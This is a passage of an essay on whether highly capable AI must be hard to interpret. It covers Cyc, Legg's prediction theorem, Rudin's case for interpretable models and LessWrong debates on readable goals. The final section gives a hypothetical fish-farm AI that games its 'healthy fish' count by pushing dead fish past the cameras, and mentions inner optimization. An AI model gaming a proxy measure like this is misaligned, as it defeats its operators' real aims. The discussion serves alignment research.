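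His model also wouldn't need to match a leading language model at everything. A model of human biology could help doctors without being able to hold a conversation. To predict text as well as a language model does, his model would have to represent the people who write the text, and he would prefer to keep them out of the data.

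## Arguments that any capable system must be hard to understand

Several people on LessWrong have argued that any system as capable as a leading language model must be hard to understand, whatever it is built from. If they are right, neither plan in the last section could work. They were mostly answering Yudkowsky's complaints about unreadable matrices. Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, who both write about AI safety, weren't sure what Yudkowsky wanted to use instead.

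### Brains, networks and hand-built systems

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that our universe looks exactly as it would if only huge numbers of simple, connected units could produce general intelligence. In such a universe, animals would get smarter by growing bigger brains, even though big heads make childbirth dangerous. Birds, which can't carry heavy brains, would pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers would spend years on specialised programs for recognising images or translating, until a student's neural network beat them all.

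1a3orn argues that a generally intelligent system probably has to be a neural network, for two reasons. Every highly intelligent animal thinks with a large network of neurons, and within a few years neural networks beat the other designs that engineers had tried for decades. He doesn't call this a proof, but he asks anyone who disagrees to say what they would predict instead.

He adds that artificial networks are the easiest to study of the networks we know can work. Neurons in a brain fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of a single connection takes a great deal of work. An artificial network runs in fixed steps, and anyone who has the file can copy it and read every weight. This is a fair point, but it compares networks only with other networks.

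### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the longest trial of a different design. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense. Books leave most common sense out because readers already have it, so Lenat's team wrote it down by hand in a logical language. One example in Lenat (1995) is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn more by reading texts and running its own experiments.

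*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the Cyc team searched ordinary texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", we know whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns don't. The team then made each fact as general as they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". General rules also greatly reduced the work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million rules to know that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the team loaded the biologists' classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one group contains the other.

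Cyc's reasoning is easy to follow. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the person is smiling. The system has rules such as:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

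Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction, which takes about half a dozen steps. It then answers that the person is smiling. The chain of steps is also its explanation, and Cyc can print it in stilted but readable English. Each rule is only usually true, so the answer is very likely but not certain.

Using so many rules quickly was much harder. Cyc had a general method for drawing conclusions from statements in its language, but it was so slow that more than a million requests in a row timed out. The team quietly switched it off about ten years before Lenat's death in 2023. By then Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialised procedures, such as one for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they did it faster and often wrote another procedure.

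In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. It grew to about 30 million rules and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use. But *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes a complaint by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) concludes that this line of research never produced a robust system with general common sense. Liu's *Cyc* calls the project a failure, made worse by its secrecy.

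Others judge Cyc more kindly. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect Cyc to replace language models but thinks researchers still have to achieve what Lenat was trying to do. The project continues, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025).

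### What the record leaves open

Cyc is strong evidence that people can't write a generally intelligent system by hand. Chess, where a small network beat decades of hand-written scoring code, supports the same conclusion. But in both cases people did the learning and then typed in the result, so neither shows whether a network could do the learning and something else could hold the result. Researchers did this with the planets, turning a trained network into a formula that predicted better than the network.

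The evidence from brains has a similar limit, because it shows only what a search by small steps finds. Evolution, like gradient descent, makes small changes to something that already works. Networks suit this kind of search because a slightly different network usually behaves only slightly differently. Evolution could not write a whole program and test it, and animals gained nothing from having brains that other animals could read.

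1a3orn's challenge still deserves an answer. Anyone who thinks the finished system can be explicit should predict that readable programs will replace trained networks in increasingly broad fields with no loss of performance. So far this has worked only in narrow fields. This record is good reason to expect the learner to be a network, but weaker reason to expect the finished system to be one.

### Black tyres

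Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asks whether programmers would write facts such as "tyres are usually black" into the source code of a highly capable AI. He was puzzling over a 2022 remark by Yudkowsky about securing AI against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules.

If the programmers did write such facts in, they would face Lenat's job on a larger scale. Even the fact that tyres are black needs a list of exceptions, because some tyres aren't black and black ones stop looking black when they're muddy. The code for a whole world of such facts would be far too long to understand. If the programmers didn't write the facts in, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns about tyres. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and nobody can read GPT-3's weights. Byrnes concludes that the finished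 system would be inscrutable either way.

Readers of the post offered two replies. One was that a learning algorithm could store what it learns in a format that people chose in advance. It might produce a billion records like this one:

```
thing:       tyre
property:    colour
usual value: black
exceptions:  muddy, painted, some bicycle tyres
evidence:    41,200 photographs, 3,100 texts
```

At ten seconds each, one person would need about 40 working years to read Cyc's 30 million rules and about 1,400 to read a billion records. But a person could look up the records on tyres, correct a mistake, or list every record that is based on a single text. We use encyclopedias this way, without reading them in full.

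The other reply was that engineers make a complicated thing secure by restricting how they build it. Programmers who write in a suitable language and follow strict rules can often prove that their program is safe, but proving almost anything about an unknown program downloaded from the internet is very hard. Mathematicians can fail to prove things about even a tiny program, such as the halving-and-tripling procedure in the first section, and nothing prevents gradient descent from producing calculations of that kind. On this view, people who want a system they can check should use a learning method that can't produce such calculations.

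These replies show that a system can hold a vast amount of knowledge and still be readable, but they leave two gaps. One is that some knowledge may not fit into records. The record above states that tyres are black, but it doesn't enable a computer to find a tyre in a photograph. Lenat and Marcus admit that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. One reader of Byrnes's post thought this settled the matter. He argued that pictures and sounds arrive as long lists of numbers, that a system has to weigh thousands of them together to reach a probability, and that anything that does so will be very like a large matrix. He is probably right about recognising things, but a capable system also does tasks such as planning a journey or checking a bill, which don't start from a list of pixels.

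The second gap is that nobody has a learning method that fills in readable records as well as gradient descent adjusts weights. Byrnes is therefore right that the learned content will be vast, and his argument holds for every system people know how to train today. Whether that content has to be unreadable depends on whether someone finds such a method.

### A diagram without its names

Suppose someone did find one, and it produced a neat diagram of causes and effects. John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that we still wouldn't understand it. Here is the sprinkler diagram from the first section, with and without its names:

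```
season -> rain      -> wet pavement -> slippery pavement
season -> sprinkler -> wet pavement

A -> B -> D -> E
A -> C -> D
```

Suppose that on a summer day it rains with probability 0.2 and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.5, independently of the rain. The pavement gets wet if either happens. It stays dry with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it is wet with probability 0.6. For someone who sees that the pavement is wet, the probability that it rained is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third. If they then notice that the sprinkler has been running, the probability of rain falls back to 0.2, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the water.

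The second diagram gives the same numbers. When D is true, B has probability one third, and this falls to 0.2 once we learn that C is true. A person can follow each step without knowing that the diagram concerns the weather. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of his bedroom and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and that affects how much he gets done the next day.

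Wentworth's premises are that a system's behaviour doesn't depend on the names of its parts, and that interpreting a system means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. To know whether a variable in a probabilistic model tracks rain, we have to compare it with actual rain, just as we have to test whether a unit in a neural network responds to trees. He concludes that logic and probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks. He thinks we're lucky that networks are winning, because nobody looks at a table of weights and thinks they understand it.

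In the reply mentioned in the first section, Byrnes argues that the number of unnamed parts matters. If a problem takes M unnamed parameters in a probabilistic model and N in a neural network, the probabilistic model is easier to understand when M is small enough. In the five-node diagram, for example, if we know that the parts are the season, rain, the sprinkler and the two states of the pavement, we can name every node from the arrows, except that B and C could be swapped. A few weeks of weather records would settle which is which, because B happens on one summer day in five and C on every second day. The same check on a network would take far longer, and it might not give a clear answer because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

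But Byrnes also thinks that a probabilistic model as capable as a person would have billions of unnamed parts inferred from data, so neither system would be understandable in practice. He suggested that the title of Wentworth's post make the more modest claim that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

I think the modest version is correct. Putting knowledge into symbols doesn't tell us what the symbols mean, and if a system learns its own symbols, someone will have to match them with the world afterwards. Cyc avoided this problem only because people chose every symbol. Explicit form still helps where it makes M much smaller than N, and a person can follow or check the steps even when the symbols have no names.

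### Legg's theorem

Some writers think a highly capable AI can't be small, citing a theorem by Legg. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved that a computer program can be a very powerful predictor only if it is very complex.

The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and always gives a guess for the next one. It can learn a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that does what it does. Legg proved that, for every number n:

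If a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity at most n, then its own complexity is greater than n − c, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or on the predictor.

The proof uses a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Take a predictor that guesses 0 first and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat:

| Digits so far | Guess | Actual next digit |
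|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010..., which is very simple, and this predictor gets every digit wrong. A better predictor would learn that pattern, but we could construct a different sequence to defeat it. The predictor plus a short instruction to output the opposite of each guess always generates the defeating sequence, so that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the defeating sequence must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be nearly n or more.

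Legg also showed that this limit is almost exact, because some predictor with a complexity only slightly above n can learn all those sequences. Solomonoff induction, a method that no computer can carry out, seems to escape the limit. Its definition is short, and it is universal, which according to *Solomonoff induction* (2026) means that it eventually predicts all computable patterns correctly.

### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

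A theorem about a predictor's length doesn't establish whether anyone can read it. A long predictor could be an encyclopedia of plain statements or a file of weights. The theorem also applies equally to predictors written as networks, Python programs or logic, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The theorem also requires the predictor to learn every sequence up to some complexity, including the ones constructed to defeat it. It doesn't give a minimum size for a system that only has to predict our world. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed only by 0s.

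Legg described a single short program that learns to predict every sequence a computer can generate in a reasonable time. After seeing n digits, it runs every program up to n digits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, then predicts the next digit using the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the digits seen so far. The only sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. If the world's events follow from laws that a computer could simulate fast enough, a short program could in principle learn to predict them.

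That program would be useless because, after 100 digits, it would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. The theorem ignores time, and Legg says a realistic version would have to limit the time available to both the sequence and the predictor, which makes the analysis much harder. Time limits are probably the better reason to expect capable systems to be large, because a system that has to answer quickly needs to store much of what a slow one could work out.

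Legg also showed that above some level of complexity, no consistent system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. He estimated the level at roughly 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text. This rules out proving that a program is an extremely general learner, but it doesn't rule out proving specific properties, such as that the program never reveals a password.

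### Does knowledge end up looking like noise?

*Glass box learners want to be black box* applies Legg's theorem to language models. Wyeth notes that the algorithm for training a transformer is fairly simple, but the trained model that people deploy, which picks up new patterns from a prompt, is very complicated. He thinks any short algorithm for intelligence will also become complicated as it learns and modifies itself.

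Besides Legg, he cites Blum's speedup theorem, which implies that for some problems there is always a faster program. One commenter explained that, in a simplified version of the proof, the faster programs gain their speed by looking up stored answers, which fits the idea that fast systems have to be large.

Wyeth's other reason is that a fully compressed file looks like noise, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. We can't shorten a list of coin tosses the way we can shorten "01" repeated fifty times. He reasons that if understanding the world means compressing what we know about it, deep knowledge will look random from outside.

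Ruthenis also starts from compression but expects the result to read like a textbook. His example of 100 thermometers in a hall helps show how the two views differ. Compression reduces the readings to the hall's temperature and 100 digits, one for each thermometer's difference from it. Those digits look random, but a reader who knows what they stand for can use any of them. So data can look like noise and still be understandable to someone who knows what it represents.

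But a maximally compressed file would compress the key as well. A readable system therefore has to be longer than the shortest possible one, just as a program with descriptive names and comments is longer than one without. Wyeth's argument doesn't rule out accepting that extra length, but it does suggest that a process that looks only for the shortest description will not produce a readable one.

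### Accuracy against readability

Many researchers assume that people must choose between an accurate model and a readable one. They reason that complex models fit data better but people can read only simple ones, so the most accurate model will be unreadable. Rudin (2018) calls this trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Her main examples use tables whose columns mean something, such as a person's age or a cable's year of installation. On such data, she writes, a neural network often does no better than a short list of rules. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using repair notes and accounts of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the different methods performed within 1% of each other. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, which exposed errors in the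 data and false assumptions, and then trying again with better data, and their most accurate models were also simple.

Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate. A simple model also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 2% of forms with two entries.

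Rudin also objects to leaving a black box in place and adding a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%. Even a model that gives similar predictions can mislead, because it may reach them from different information. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

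Cynthia Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the proposal. Rudin hadn't found a decision in medicine, criminal justice or finance that needed a black box.

This argument is strong for the problems it covers, but in those problems people have already reduced the data to meaningful variables, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, before any learning starts. Images, speech and text don't come with such variables. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some kinds of readability into vision models without losing accuracy. A critic in a LessWrong discussion pointed to an experiment on recognising certain speech sounds, in which a neural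 network scored about 0.95 and a small decision tree about 0.75, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, but more recent work fits the same division. The formula for cloud cover matched neural networks in accuracy, using five inputs that meteorologists already understood. For language, OpenAI's readable sparse models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. So accuracy and readability do conflict in the fields where neural networks have made the most difference, but this isn't a general law.

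### Readable goals and an unreadable world model

Some people accept that a capable system's knowledge will be unreadable and ask only that its goals be readable. One reader of Byrnes's post described this position using AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent in which one part predicts what will happen and another scores the outcomes. A machine far more intelligent than people would know many things we don't, so we couldn't expect to follow all its predictions, but its goals could be short. The reader hoped that researchers might find a similar division inside a trained network and replace the goals it had learned in training with goals that people had written.

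According to another reader, Yudkowsky's early plans were of this kind. A small team would work out the mathematics of a system that could improve itself without changing its goals. Its makers might never understand the final version, but they would have a proof that it still had the goals they gave it.

One difficulty is that goals refer to things in the world. Imagine that a fish farm lets an AI control its pumps, with this goal:

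```
def score(cameras):
    return count_healthy_fish(cameras)
```

The goal is easy to read, but `count_healthy_fish` is a neural network that looks at pictures from the tanks, and it may have learned to count any moving fish. The system could then score well by turning up the pumps until the current carried dead fish past the cameras. Wentworth's point about names applies to goals too, because the system pursues whatever the network counts, even if that differs from what the programmer meant by "healthy fish."

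Today's networks may also have no separate part that holds their goals. Wyeth doubts that a simple algorithm makes it easier to tell what a system is aiming for. The goal of a language model's first stage of training can be written in one line: give the next token as high a probability as possible. But a network trained for one goal may end up pursuing another, a problem Wyeth calls inner optimization. He suspects that even the simplest algorithm that could grow into an intelligent system would have this problem.

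The split works better when the goal refers to something people can measure without a learned model, such as the water level in the tank in the last section. Readable design can also block particular failures. One commenter on Wyeth's post described an AI that does something absurd because someone promises it an enormous reward, which it considers very unlikely but too big to ignore. If its designers can see how it assigns probabilities, they can limit those probabilities so that such promises never work. The same commenter added that blocking some failures doesn't make a system safe, and that understanding a system well "often" just means knowing how it will kill you. Wyeth expects that a deeper understanding of intelligence would still lead to safer systems, mainly because designers could choose the systems' goals more wisely.
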